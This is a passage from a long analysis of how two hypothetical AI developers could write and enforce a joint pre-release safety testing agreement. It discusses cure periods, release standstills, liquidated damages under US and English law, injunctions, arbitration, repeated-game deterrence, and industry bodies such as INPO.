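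South may also have reason to doubt that North will perform before the deadline arrives. Five days before access is due, for example, North's engineers might still be ignoring South's questions about how to connect. Section 2-609, in the New York State Senate's *Right to Adequate Assurance of Performance* (2014), allows a party with reasonable grounds for worry to demand in writing an adequate assurance that the other side will perform. While it waits, it can suspend its own performance where that is commercially reasonable, except for anything the other side has already paid for or otherwise earned. Failure to provide adequate assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, counts as a refusal to perform the contract.

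New York's highest court has extended this right to demand assurance beyond contracts for goods. In 1989 the utility Niagara Mohawk agreed to buy electricity from Norcon, a power producer, for 25 years. By February 1994 the utility expected Norcon to owe it more than $610 million in credits by the end of the contract's second pricing period. It doubted that Norcon could repay them and demanded an assurance, and Norcon sued. In its 1998 opinion, *Norcon Power Partners, L.P. v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (FindLaw), the court allowed such demands under long-term commercial contracts between companies when the contracts are too complex for the parties to foresee and negotiate every form of security.

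A multi-year testing agreement fits that description fairly well. But the judges deliberately ruled narrowly, and a New York appeals court later held, in a decision published by New York Courts, that the ruling did not apply to a sale of real estate. North could also argue that late access was easy to foresee, so South should have negotiated protection against it. Writing the right into the contract is safer than relying on the ruling.

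The 30-day limit would have to be shorter, because it is longer than the whole testing period. If South sent a demand on the morning access was due, it could go unanswered until after the release. Nolo's *What Is a Demand for Adequate Assurance Letter?* advises the party making the demand to set its own deadline, because otherwise the other side may have the full 30 days. Two working days would be enough for North to say whether its model will be ready.

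### Why an ordinary cure period fails

Suppose the contract gives a party 10 working days to cure any breach after it receives notice. North opens access to the release candidate late, 8 working days before launch, and South sends a notice that morning. The cure period ends two working days after launch, so North can release the model on schedule and South cannot end the agreement until the model is already public. South's lawyers probably thought the clause would protect South, but it lets North delay access.

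US government purchasing rules address a similar problem. Officials must give a supplier a cure notice before they end a contract for default ahead of the delivery date. Under *Delinquency notices*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, they should not send one if too little time remains before delivery for a realistic cure period of 10 days. A chance to cure is meaningless if it doesn't fit into the schedule. North and South can't solve their problem by leaving out the notice, though, because South wants the testing more than it wants to end the contract.

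South made matters worse by waiting to send notice. It knew the release date, so it knew on the first morning that access was missing. Sending notice that day would have reduced the harm but not prevented it. The cure deadline would have fallen 10 working days before launch, and North could have waited until that deadline to cure, leaving South 10 days of access and North no time to answer the report.

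The release date therefore has to move when access is late. North and South can agree that North will not release a model until 20 working days after South can run both versions. If North provides access three days late, the release moves by three days. If North never provides access, the agreement bars it from releasing the model. This standstill protects South's testing period without giving it a veto, because the standstill ends after the 20 days even if South dislikes what it found.

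North could break this promise too. But a launch during a standstill would be public and deliberate, and North couldn't excuse it by saying an engineer was busy, so South would have much less to prove if it asked a court for an order or damages.

### A cure procedure for a 20-day window

South should send its notice by the end of the first working day after a missed deadline, with a copy to the auditor. The model notice in the US purchasing rules begins with a blank where the official specifies the failure, and South's notice needs to be just as specific. South should identify the clause and the version, attach the access log, and state what North must do, by when, and which of its own duties South will suspend in the meantime.

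South must list both failures. In a Restatement example, a buyer rejects defective goods but gives an insufficient reason, so the seller never fixes the real defects and the buyer can no longer rely on those defects. If South complained only about the late release candidate, North could open access to it, do nothing about the safeguards-off version, and argue that South had never asked for that version.

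North then has two working days to reply with a date or an excuse. This is short but not unusual, since a guide for government contractors in National Law Review focuses on the first 72 hours after a cure notice arrives. North has no more than 10 working days from the notice to supply whatever is missing. This period no longer endangers the public, because the standstill lasts as long as the breach does. The limit only determines when South can withhold its own next model and ask for other remedies.

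During those days, South should test whatever it has received. North should keep its logs and not give any customers access to the model, even the selected partners who often get models early. Both should continue to report break-ins.

North has to prove that it has cured the failure. An email saying "access is now open" proves little if South's account doesn't work. The auditor checks that the file fingerprints match, that South's log records a successful run, and that the safeguards-off version passes the acceptance test. The 20 days begin on the first day South could run both versions properly.

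South could abuse this by claiming that a working model was broken, since every day of argument delays a rival's product. The auditor should therefore settle questions of fact within two working days. If it finds that the model worked, the days South spent complaining count towards its 20. An auditor may not be competent to decide whether a breach is material, because that is a legal question, but an arbitrator whom the companies appointed in advance could decide it within five working days. The companies could avoid most such disputes by agreeing in writing that it is a material breach to give access more than three working days late or to fail to provide a safeguards-off version by the due date.

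After curing a breach, North still owes compensation for any loss the delay caused, and the breach stays on its record. Under the Restatement, judges expect more patience from parties in a continuing relationship, but earlier failures under the same contract make a new one look more serious. North and South can agree that after two late deliveries in twelve months, a company that is late again has no right to a cure period, and the other may withhold its own model at once. The standstill applies to every late delivery.

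### What North could offer

On the day North opens access to the release candidate, with 8 working days left, it has four realistic offers.

| North's offer | What South gets | What the public gets | Cure or substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the release by 12 working days and supply the safeguards-off version at once | All the promised testing, late | Full testing before anyone uses the model | Cure |
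| Limited release while testing finishes | All the promised testing, but partly after the first customers have access | Full testing before wide use | Cure for the wider public, substitute for the first users |
| Outside testing at North's cost | Someone else's findings | Some testing before release, depending on the time available | Substitute |
| Testing after release | All the promised testing, after launch | Fixes to a model already in use | Substitute |

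Postponing the release is the only full cure, and a twelve-day delay is enough only if both versions are available immediately. If North needs five more working days to make the safeguards-off version, it has to delay the release by 17 days or lose five of the days it needs to answer South's findings. Two or three weeks of lost sales on a flagship model may cost North far more than the testing itself, so it will be tempted to offer one of the other three cures. It will probably describe them as equivalent to postponement.

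A limited release is the most tempting compromise, but it would be a further breach by North unless South agreed in writing, because a launch to selected customers is a release under the contract. North could begin with a few dozen vetted customers, watch how they use the model and withdraw it if South finds a problem. This would greatly reduce the number of people who could misuse the model, but a model that acts on its own can do damage with a single customer.

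Outside testing makes sense if North is late because it doesn't want a competitor to handle its safeguards-off version. A neutral tester could examine that version and give South a summary. More testers can also run more tests in eight days, though they can't shorten a test that takes two weeks or give North more time to fix what they find. But South loses the chance to try attacks that only its own engineers know. Outside testing is a decent substitute if North also postpones the release, but a poor one if North uses it to keep its launch date.

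Testing after release, the only kind in OpenAI and Anthropic's 2026 draft, is better than nothing. If customers reach a model through an API, North can still correct weaknesses that South finds, but if North publishes the model's weights, people can keep copies that North can never correct or withdraw. South should refuse an offer of testing after release for any model with published weights, and accept it for other models only in addition to something better.

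### Security emergencies and other excuses

Suppose attackers break into North's network three days before access is due. North locks its systems, tells South the next morning and shows the auditor the evidence. The contract allows a delay for a security emergency, so North owes no compensation for the delay.

Even when North's failure is excused, South can hold back its own next model until North's arrives, because South promised an exchange. The Restatement's rules on suspension apply to excused failures too. If an actress dies in the first week of a six-month engagement, her estate owes the theatre nothing, but the theatre can stop paying her salary. South couldn't hold back its model if it had agreed to bear the risk of North not delivering. In another Open Casebook example, a plumber is to be paid "on condition that" the building's owner has paid the main contractor. If a judge reads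 this as leaving the risk with the plumber, the plumber has to keep working unpaid when the owner doesn't pay. South should refuse any wording that would oblige it to share its models even when North is excused from sharing its own.

An excuse should also cover only what the problem caused. A break-in may explain why North opened access twelve days late, but not how North was still ready to launch on the original date. If the emergency delays testing, it should delay the release by the same number of days. The standstill does this automatically and also removes most of the benefit of inventing an emergency.

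A government ban is harder to handle because it may have no end date. If officials forbid North to share its safeguards-off version with South, an indefinite standstill would punish North for obeying the law. In that case, the auditor should be able to approve a substitute, such as testing by a government centre or by an outside evaluator whom the officials accept. North would have to show the auditor the order itself. An informal request that North could have declined should not count as a ban.

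### How South could lose its rights by saying nothing

South receives the release candidate with 8 days left and starts testing at once. Its engineers are pleased to have it, and nobody tells the lawyers. A month later, South gives North its own next model on schedule, and only afterward complains about the missing safeguards-off version.

North can now argue waiver, which means that South gave up a right by its words or conduct. In the Restatement's example, a buyer is paying for a building plot in instalments, and the seller fails to pave the streets. The buyer knows this but pays the next instalment anyway. The buyer can then no longer refuse the remaining payments because of the unpaved streets, and can claim only for the delay. South may have made the same mistake by handing over its own model. It could still claim compensation for any loss it can prove, but it would have given up its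 best means of putting pressure on North.

South can avoid this without refusing the late model by stating in writing, before it starts testing, that it accepts access without giving up its rights over the delay or the missing version. Under section 2-609 of the Commercial Code, a buyer who accepts a faulty delivery keeps the right to demand assurances about the next one. The contract can include the same rule and provide that only a signed letter waives a right. Such clauses help, but judges sometimes find that the parties' behaviour overrode them.

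If South accepts three late models in a row without complaint, North may reasonably believe that 8 days are acceptable, and South will look unreasonable if it treats the fourth as a material breach. South can usually restore the original deadline by telling North in good time that it will insist on 20 days from the next model, unless North has already relied on the looser practice in a way that would make the change unfair. The engineer who receives late access needs to know this rule first, so South's lawyers should give its testing team a one-paragraph reply to send before anyone runs the first test.

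## Contract remedies and what they can recover

North's time to cure has run out, eight working days before its planned launch. South has the release candidate but not the safeguards-off version, and North intends to launch as planned, at least 12 working days before the standstill allows. South has six possible remedies.

| Remedy | What South must prove | Speed | What it gives South |
|---|---|---|---|
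| Damages (compensation set by a court) | The breach, and the size of the loss it caused | Usually years | Probably its wasted costs |
| Liquidated damages (a sum fixed in the contract) | The breach; North can then attack the sum as a penalty | Months or years if North refuses to pay | The agreed sum, if it survives |
| Deposit held by a third party | The breach, to the auditor's satisfaction | Days | A similar sum, already collected |
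| Order to perform or not to release | A breach that money cannot put right | Days for a temporary order | The missing version, or time to test |
| Suspension of its own duties | A material breach, if North sues | Same day | Pressure on North |
| Termination | An uncured material breach, if North sues | Same day | Freedom from the contract |

Suspension and termination are the fastest remedies because South needs nobody's permission, but neither gives it any testing time. Termination also ends South's access to North's later models, so it makes sense only if South no longer expects North to deliver them.

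### What South could recover in damages

Damages are meant to leave the injured party as well off as performance would have. Under the Restatement's formula, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, a court adds the value the injured party lost to any other loss the breach caused, then subtracts the costs that party avoided. The formula works well when there is a market price. In one of the casebook's examples, the buyers of a Missouri restaurant backed out of a $290,000 purchase two days before closing. The owner eventually sold for $235,000, claimed the difference plus the cost of holding the property in the meantime, and won $95,547.30.

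South can't cite a market price for two weeks with a rival's unreleased model. One of the Restatement's invented examples is closer to its position. A landowner agrees to pay a neighbour to drill an oil well on the neighbour's land, because the result will show whether there is oil under both properties. They expect that finding oil would add $1 million to the value of the landowner's property. The neighbour refuses to drill, and other exploration then shows that the region has no oil, so the landowner's lost benefit is zero.

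South also bargained for information. If North's model proves harmless, North can argue that the missing tests would have found nothing, so South lost nothing. If the model proves dangerous, the tests would have been very valuable, but mainly to the people the model harmed.

South could claim its wasted spending instead. If it can prove that keeping eight testers and a block of computing time free for North's model cost $400,000, it could seek that amount, though North would reply that some of those testers did other useful work. South might also want compensation for customers it lost because an accident with North's model reduced their confidence in AI, but it would struggle to show how many left for that reason.

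Even an easy claim can take years. The restaurant's buyers backed out in the summer of 2003, after complaining about two missing televisions and a couple of mirrors, and the appeal court did not rule until January 2008.

### Why the people in danger usually cannot sue

An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone to whom the parties intended to give a right. The standard example is the person named to receive a life insurance payout. Someone who merely happens to benefit has no such right, and most people whom a joint testing agreement protects would probably be in this group.

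New York's highest court decided a similar case in 1928. A water company had a contract with the city of Rensselaer to supply water to its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, and its owner claimed that the company had failed to provide enough water. Judge Cardozo held that the owner could not sue on the contract because the city had not meant to make the company answerable to every resident. The users of an AI model are in a weaker position than the warehouse owner, since neither North nor South represents them as a city represents its residents.

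Drafters usually remove any remaining doubt with a clause stating that only the parties can enforce the contract. If outsiders had rights under it, millions of people might claim after a single accident, for sums that no insurer would cover. Outsiders could also object when North and South wanted to change a deadline or settle a dispute. Injured users might claim that South had tested North's model carelessly, and a company facing that risk might prefer not to test at all.

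The clause prevents the people with the most to lose from enforcing the promise. North and South could instead let one named outsider, such as a non-profit evaluator, ask a court to block an early release but not to award money. Each company would then face at most one additional opponent. The evaluator would have no commercial reason to delay either company's product, but it would need money for lawyers.

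### The sum that would remove North's gain

A $400,000 award would hardly influence North's decision. Suppose each working day of early release earns North $5 million in extra profit. Launching 12 working days early would then earn it $60 million, and it would keep more than $59 million after paying South's damages.

A sanction of $60 million would remove this gain only if North always had to pay it. If South and the auditor detect 60% of breaches, North can expect to pay 0.6 × $60 million, or $36 million on average, and still comes out $24 million ahead. To find the sum at which North gains nothing on average, divide the gain by the chance of having to pay:

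$60 million ÷ 0.6 = $100 million.

A sanction of exactly $100 million would leave North indifferent, so it has to be slightly higher to deter North. If better checks by the auditor raised detection to 90%, about $67 million would be enough, but if detection fell to 30%, North and South would need a sanction of $200 million.

The 60% figure best fits hidden breaches, such as passing off a new model as a minor update. A launch during a standstill is public, so detection is close to certain and $60 million would be about right. The contract could set different sums for open and hidden breaches.

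The calculation also assumes that a court will enforce the whole sum. If the chance of that is only 50%, the chance that North pays for a hidden breach falls to 30%, and the sum needed rises to $200 million. But a judge is more likely to reject a larger sum, so raising it may weaken deterrence.

### How American and English courts would treat $100 million

American law limits the sum that parties can fix as damages. Section 356 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* allows only an amount that is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty. New York courts apply much the same test. The Washington Court of Appeals (1989) explained that the test rests on the principle that damages should compensate and not punish.

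The deterrence sum would almost certainly fail. It is 250 times the loss that South can prove, and North and South calculated it from North's profit, which is not part of the rule. South could argue that its loss is hard to measure. That argument has some force, because American courts began to allow agreed sums precisely for losses that were hard to establish, according to the International Franchise Association (2026). But the courts still expected the parties to have tried to estimate the loss. Doubt about whether South lost $400,000 or $4 million cannot justify $100 million. The $60 million version would probably fail too, leaving South with ordinary damages.

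A court is much more likely to enforce a smaller daily sum. North and South might estimate that each day of missing access costs the tester $150,000 in idle staff, reserved computers and outside experts hired to replace some of the work. North would owe $1.8 million for twelve days. They should keep the calculation on file. Daily sums are common in construction. The Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper, advises capping them to make them easier to defend. It also cites a California appeal court decision upholding a charge of 10 cents per square foot per day against a shop tenant that had broken its promise to stay open.

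*Sales and Leases Outline* notes that contracts often contain a statement that the agreed sum is not a penalty. North and South may as well include one, but it won't make a figure enforceable if they cannot explain it.

English courts give the parties more freedom. Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the test is whether the burden on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in performance, and that interest can extend beyond compensation.

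Talal El Makdessi and a partner sold control of a Middle Eastern advertising group for up to $147.5 million, payable in stages, and promised not to compete with it. Makdessi broke that promise. The group recovered $500,000 from him, and under the contract he also lost his right to the later payments. The judges upheld that loss because the buyer had paid for the sellers' loyalty, and no court could calculate how much less it would have paid without it.

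In the other dispute, a motorist, Mr Beavis, overstayed a free two-hour parking limit by 56 minutes. ParkingEye, which managed the car park, charged him £85 although it had lost nothing. The judges upheld the charge because it kept spaces available, and they took account of the interests of the landowner, the shops, their customers and the public. DiMatteo (2018), in *An Examination of Judicial Reasoning*, writes that the terms in both disputes would have been unenforceable under the traditional criteria.

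South could make good use of this case because it wants to keep its own users safe and avoid losing sales to rivals that skip their tests. The judges discussed an older case in which the tyre maker Dunlop charged dealers £5 for every tyre they sold below the list price. One such sale cost Dunlop nothing, but widespread undercutting would have damaged its whole business. South can similarly argue that a single early launch costs it little, but that the agreement will collapse if early launches become normal. The parking case also gives South some basis for citing the public's interests. When two well-advised companies of similar strength negotiate a contract, English judges start from a strong presumption that the companies know best what is legitimate.

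None of this guarantees that a court would enforce the full $100 million. The UK Supreme Court accepted deterrence as a purpose but ruled out punishment for its own sake. It also compared the £85 parking charge with what local authorities charge, and joint testing agreements have no customary charges to use for comparison. The first $60 million is easier to defend, because a smaller sum would leave North better off for breaking its promise. The other $40 million makes North pay for breaches that nobody caught, which looks more like punishment. An English court might enforce $60 million for a deliberate early launch, but the outcome is hard to predict.

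North and South could choose English law for this reason. A New York judge would usually respect that choice, though North might argue that enforcing a penalty violates New York's public policy. Some lawyers would rather abolish the restriction on penalties everywhere. *A theory of efficient penalty* argues for this, noting that a party that mainly wants timely performance may want a penalty clause as an extra incentive. The English judges kept the rule, though they doubted that courts would invent it today.

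### Other ways to take away the gain

Drafters can try to avoid the penalty rule by replacing North's promise to wait 20 days with an obligation to pay $60 million if it releases a model sooner. In England a payment that does not depend on a breach cannot be a penalty, although judges look at the substance of a clause and may disregard its wording. Even if this works, it is a bad bargain for South. North would be buying permission to skip the tests, and South could not ask a judge to stop the launch because North would not have broken a promise.

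A court can occasionally make a party that breaks an agreement give up some of what it gained by doing so. In 2015 the US Supreme Court found that Nebraska had used more river water than its agreement with Kansas allowed. The water was worth more to Nebraska's farmers than to those in Kansas, so compensation alone would have left Nebraska with a profit. The court ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and another $1.8 million out of its gain. That agreement had the force of federal law, and judges seldom award a share of the gain in ordinary contract cases. South might reasonably ask for one if the other party deliberately launched during a standstill, but it should not count on getting the money.

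### A deposit held by a third party

North and South could each deposit money with a bank, with instructions to pay it to the other party if the auditor certifies a breach. If the auditor certified that North had breached, South would receive North's deposit within days, and North would have to sue to get it back.

A deposit makes payment faster but does not allow a larger sum. The UK Supreme Court noted that a forfeited deposit can be a penalty, citing a Jamaican land sale in which the seller could not keep a 25% deposit because 10% was customary. American law on the sale of goods is similar. Under the official comment, published in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a buyer forfeits an advance payment only if the amount is a reasonable estimate of damages. A bond does not allow a larger sum either, because section 356 limits recovery on a penal bond to the actual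 loss.

A larger deposit also costs each company more in lost earnings, even if no one breaks the agreement. If each company locked away $100 million that could otherwise earn 5% a year, it would give up as much as $5 million annually. A $2 million deposit would cost up to $100,000 a year and would cover the $1.8 million in daily charges.

The companies also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If South does, it has a reason to look for trivial breaches. If the money goes to a fund for independent testing instead, South has less reason to complain without cause, and the public benefits. But a payment to someone else is hard to describe as compensation for South's loss, so an American court may be less willing to enforce it. A sensible split would pay South its estimated costs and send a modest remainder to the testing fund.

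### Orders to perform and orders not to release

South's difficulty in proving a financial loss helps it if it asks for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. Courts normally refuse such an order when money would be an adequate substitute. They are more willing to grant it when the thing promised is unique, as land is, or when the loss is hard to calculate. *Sales and Leases* gives the example of a steel maker that promises a distributor its entire output for five years and withdraws after one. Nobody can say how much steel the distributor would have received in the other four, so a court may well order the steel maker to continue. South's loss is similarly hard to calculate, and South cannot buy North's safeguards-off version anywhere else.

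A judge may still hesitate to order North to produce that version. If North sent a poor one, South would have to return to court, and the judge would have to learn to tell a good safeguards-off version from a bad one. In 1997 Britain's highest court refused to order a supermarket chain to keep a loss-making shop open, partly because the order could have required constant supervision by the court. The acceptance test and the auditor would reduce this problem for North and South.

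An injunction against releasing the model is much easier to supervise, because anyone can see whether North has launched it. This is another reason to write the standstill as a clear promise not to release. The contract should also state that paying the agreed sum does not buy permission to launch. Otherwise North will argue that the companies have already put a price on early release and that South should accept the money.

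A final judgment might arrive years after the launch. South therefore needs a temporary order, which a judge can grant within a day or two in an urgent case and extend after a hearing. South generally has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that an order would be fairer than letting North launch. The access log should be enough to show most of the first point. The second is harder to show because the clearest harm would fall on other people. South would do better to stress that it would itself lose the chance to find dangers before the model is in use, and time to protect its own systems against attackers who use that model.

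Federal judges also consider the public interest, so danger to outsiders counts directly, whereas it hardly counts in a claim for damages. North will say that the public also benefits from a better model, perhaps one that helps doctors or programmers. South will answer that a short delay does the public little harm, while harm from an untested model may be permanent. I expect many judges would find this persuasive for a 12-day delay, but much less so for one without an end date.

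The biggest obstacle may be the security that courts usually require before they grant a temporary injunction. If South later loses the case, North can claim its losses from the delay out of that security. On the figures above, those losses could reach $60 million, so South might have to risk that much to enforce a promise worth $400,000 to it in damages. North and South can agree in advance on security of, say, $1 million, and on a statement that early release causes harm that money cannot repair. A judge need not follow either term, but both would help.

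A temporary order can settle most of the dispute. If North has to wait 12 working days before launching and hands over the missing version on the first day, South gets almost all the testing it bargained for and may have little reason to continue the case. An order that comes after the launch is worth less, especially if North has published the model's weights.

### Arbitration, emergency arbitrators and secrecy

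North and South may prefer an arbitrator, a private judge whom they choose and pay. They can choose someone who already understands AI evaluations, which saves time explaining terms such as "safeguards-off version". An arbitrator's award is also easier to enforce abroad than most court judgments, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty that requires their courts to recognise such awards. The drawbacks are the cost and the very limited right of appeal. An arbitrator also normally has no power over outsiders, such as a cloud company that is about to offer North's model to its customers.

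Appointing arbitrators after a dispute begins can take weeks or months. Many arbitration bodies therefore offer an emergency arbitrator, who can make temporary orders before the main panel exists. In 2013 an emergency arbitrator ordered Yahoo to resume moving its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to the system of its rival Microsoft, as their contract required, and a federal judge in New York confirmed the order within weeks.

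An emergency arbitrator might not rule until after the launch. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, the arbitrator normally has up to 15 days to decide after receiving the file, but South has only eight working days, which is at most 12 calendar days if no holiday intervenes. An emergency arbitrator also cannot fine or jail anyone for ignoring an order, so South might still need a judge. North and South would be safer if the arbitrator they appoint in advance for material breaches also had to rule on any early launch within two working days, and if they kept the right to ask a court for a temporary order at any time.

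Arbitration probably appeals to both companies mainly for its secrecy. The evidence in a dispute could include an unreleased model's weaknesses, working jailbreaks and North's launch plans. Courts can seal documents, but they tend to presume that cases are public. If North had to risk exposing such material whenever it defended itself, it might never sign the agreement, and South might hesitate to sue.

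The same secrecy could hide a pattern of breaches. North could break its agreements with three developers, settle each case privately and still have a clean public record when it signed a fourth agreement. Customers would not know that nobody had fully tested a model they were using. Arbitrators would also have few earlier decisions to guide them on what counts as adequate access.

North and South can keep the evidence secret and publish the result. Within five working days of a decision, the arbitrator would release a short statement naming the company in breach, the duty it broke and the number of testing days the other company lost. North could ask the arbitrator to remove technical details, but not the finding. The confidentiality clause should also let both companies warn the authorities about a dangerous model, even during the arbitration.

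## Enforcement by rivals and industry bodies without a court

South has eight working days before North's launch, and a judge or arbitrator may need longer. South can also sanction North directly, and so can an industry body that both companies have joined. These sanctions work only if North wants something the others can take away, such as access to South's models, the trust of its own customers, or membership in the industry body.

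### What South and an industry body can do themselves

South can withhold its own next model at once, much as Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in 2025. But this has no effect on North until South has a new model to test, which may be months after North's launch.

Withholding findings works faster and is much more dangerous. Suppose South finds a jailbreak that makes North's release candidate write working attack code. If South withholds this finding until North hands over the version without safeguards, North may launch with the weakness, which would harm people outside the agreement. South should therefore report anything it finds in North's model, even during a dispute. It can still withhold help it never owed North, such as its testing software or its engineers' advice.

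South could also publish the failure before the launch. A bank or hospital may wait to buy if it learns that testers got only 8 of their 20 days and one of the two versions. Of South's sanctions, only publicity can reduce what North earns from this launch. But customers will discount an accusation from a competitor, so the auditor should check the logs and publish the same kind of short notice that an arbitrator would. North should get a day to add its response.

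An industry body can go further by increasing its penalties in steps. It might send a private warning after one short delay and publish a notice after the next. If the delays continue, it could withdraw its certificate from the model, stop other members' models from going to North for two rounds, and finally expel North. Small early penalties matter because members hesitate to impose a drastic one on a company they will need next month. The body could also fine North, but a member can leave rather than pay.

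Losing a certificate hurts a developer only if buyers, insurers or governments ask to see one. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that few people would have an incentive to honour something that looked like an industry stamp. They add that a certificate describes a model on one day, while developers keep changing their models. They favour certifying a company's testing and monitoring processes instead. Withdrawal would then be a harsher penalty, because North would lose the certificate for all its models at once.

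Expulsion protects the public least, although it sounds like the strongest sanction. A surgeon who loses a licence has to stop operating, but an expelled developer could go on selling its models and would no longer have to submit them for joint testing.

### The condition under which cheating does not pay

Two AI developers that agree to joint pre-deployment testing are in what game theorists call a repeated game. Both choose whether to comply at every release, so if one breaks the agreement, the other can punish it in the next round.

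Suppose each round of testing is worth v to North as long as both companies cooperate. This value comes from the weaknesses South finds in North's models and from what North learns by testing South's. If North cheats in one round, it gains an extra g. South notices with probability p and, if it does, never cooperates again. North multiplies anything it will receive one round from now by a weight d, between 0 and 1. The weight is low if North is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

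To North today, all the future rounds together are worth

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv ÷ (1 − d).

By cheating once, North puts this amount at risk with probability p. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × dv ÷ (1 − d) ≥ g.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and collecting the terms in d gives

d ≥ g ÷ (g + pv).

The condition is the same for a company that plans to cheat in every round until someone catches it.

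If North would earn $60 million by launching 12 working days early, each future round of cooperation is worth $10 million to it (v), and the chance of detection is 60%, then the weight it gives each round relative to the previous one (d) must be at least 60 ÷ (60 + 0.6 × 10), or about 0.91, to deter an early launch. At that weight, the future rounds are worth $100 million to North, which is also how large a contractual penalty would have to be. Unlike the penalty, the threat of losing future cooperation works without a court, but only if North values the future that highly.

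The weight d depends on both the interest rate and the chance that the agreement survives. Suppose the companies hold two rounds a year, interest is 5% a year, and North sees a 10% chance before each round that the arrangement will collapse for some unrelated reason. Half a year's interest takes only 2% or 3% off a payment, so interest alone would leave d at about 0.98. The chance of collapse lowers it to about 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.88, which is below the required 0.91, so North gains by cheating.

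The result depends heavily on the other numbers too.

| Situation | Gain g ($ million) | Value per round v ($ million) | Detection p | Weight d needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve days early, as above | 60 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| The same launch in the open, so that South always notices | 60 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Two days early | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Early launch worth twice as much because of a share sale | 120 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
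| North is far ahead and learns little from South | 60 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Five partners, each worth $10 million, all stop cooperating | 60 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The table suggests that South's threat can prevent small delays fairly well, but can prevent a big early launch only with difficulty. Adding partners helps more than improving detection, though competition law may forbid the partners from punishing North together.

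The formula also assumes that South will carry out its threat. If South ends cooperation for good, it gives up its own benefits from every later round, so after a breach it may prefer to accept an apology and start again. If North expects that, the threat will deter it much less. South might also mistake a faulty log for evidence of a breach, and both companies would then lose all the later benefits of cooperation.

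A shorter suspension is easier to believe but deters less. If North values each round at 0.95 times the one before, losing three rounds costs it about $27 million, or an expected $16 million given a 60% chance of detection. That is enough to deter North from launching about three days early. A permanent suspension would deter early launches that gain North up to $114 million.

### Changing leads, share prices and the last round

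Ignoring interest, a weight of 0.91 means that North expects about ten more rounds over five years. Few people in AI would confidently predict who will be worth cooperating with in five years. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the shock in July when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic much sooner than many had expected. A company that sees its lead shrinking will value twelve extra days of sales more. It may also doubt that its partner will still have anything to teach it next year. Moonshot has no agreement with North or South, so it can launch while they wait for each other's tests.

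Investors create the same pressure. Kahn noted that OpenAI was preparing for a closely watched first sale of shares to the public. If North's share sale falls in the same month as a launch, a delay could cost it far more than lost subscriptions, while the benefits of cooperation would build over years and hardly show in a quarterly report. An executive who expects to leave in two years has even less reason to care about round ten.

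Repeated games also deter cheating less when the players think they know roughly when the game will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so North has no reason to comply in it. South knows this and gains nothing by complying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real companies do not reason this strictly, and they never know for certain which round is the last. But Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, writes that artificial general intelligence, an AI with all of a human's cognitive abilities, is "probably only a few short years away". A developer that believes this, and believes that whoever builds it first will stay ahead, may think only a few rounds are left.

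Mark Zuckerberg is less worried because, in Fladgate's September summary of his view, developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. He has a point, since a model that caused a disaster would also ruin its developer's sales, which makes g smaller than an estimate based only on the extra sales. But much of the harm would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and North has no commercial reason to count that harm.

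### Traders who cannot do without one another

The best evidence that private sanctions can work comes from trades whose members all deal with one another. Lisa Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied New York's diamond dealers, who traded valuable stones on credit with little paperwork. Members of their club promised to take disputes to its arbitrators instead of a court. The club kept a ruling secret as long as the loser obeyed it. If he did not, the club posted a notice for the other dealers to see and informed diamond exchanges abroad. Very few people would then trade with him.

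Her later study of cotton, *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001), describes a similar system. Merchants and mills wrote detailed trading rules, and specialist arbitrators applied them quite literally. A merchant who ignored an award could lose his membership, and the news spread quickly in a trade where a few families and firms had known each other for decades.

An expelled dealer lost the formula's v from a whole market, not just from one partner. The most common offence, failing to pay, was almost certain to be detected because the victim always knew. Many dealers also expected their sons to join the business, so the last round was a long way off.

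These conditions can disappear. Barak Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) describes how trust among diamond dealers broke down as their industry changed. The rules and arbitrators remained, but the trade no longer supported them as it had.

### Operators who share the blame for an accident

Nuclear power offers a closer parallel to joint testing, because engineers from one company inspect another company's dangerous equipment. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their motive. A second serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against every plant in the country, so even a careful operator had good reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants.

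The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, partly staffed by people on loan from other operators, to each plant every year or two. They watch the work, interview employees and grade the plant. The grades are not public, but the chief executives hear them in front of their peers at a private meeting. Executives who are used to being in charge apparently find this very unpleasant. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account.

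Peer pressure still failed at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's leadership a harshly critical assessment, and the company's president and chairman soon left. Rees's account suggests that INPO's opinion mattered so much because it was backed by a regulator that could close plants.

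Operators could also be frank with each other because most American electricity companies in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own region. An engineer from Ohio who learned how a plant in Georgia was run could not use that knowledge to take its customers.

### A programme with no penalties

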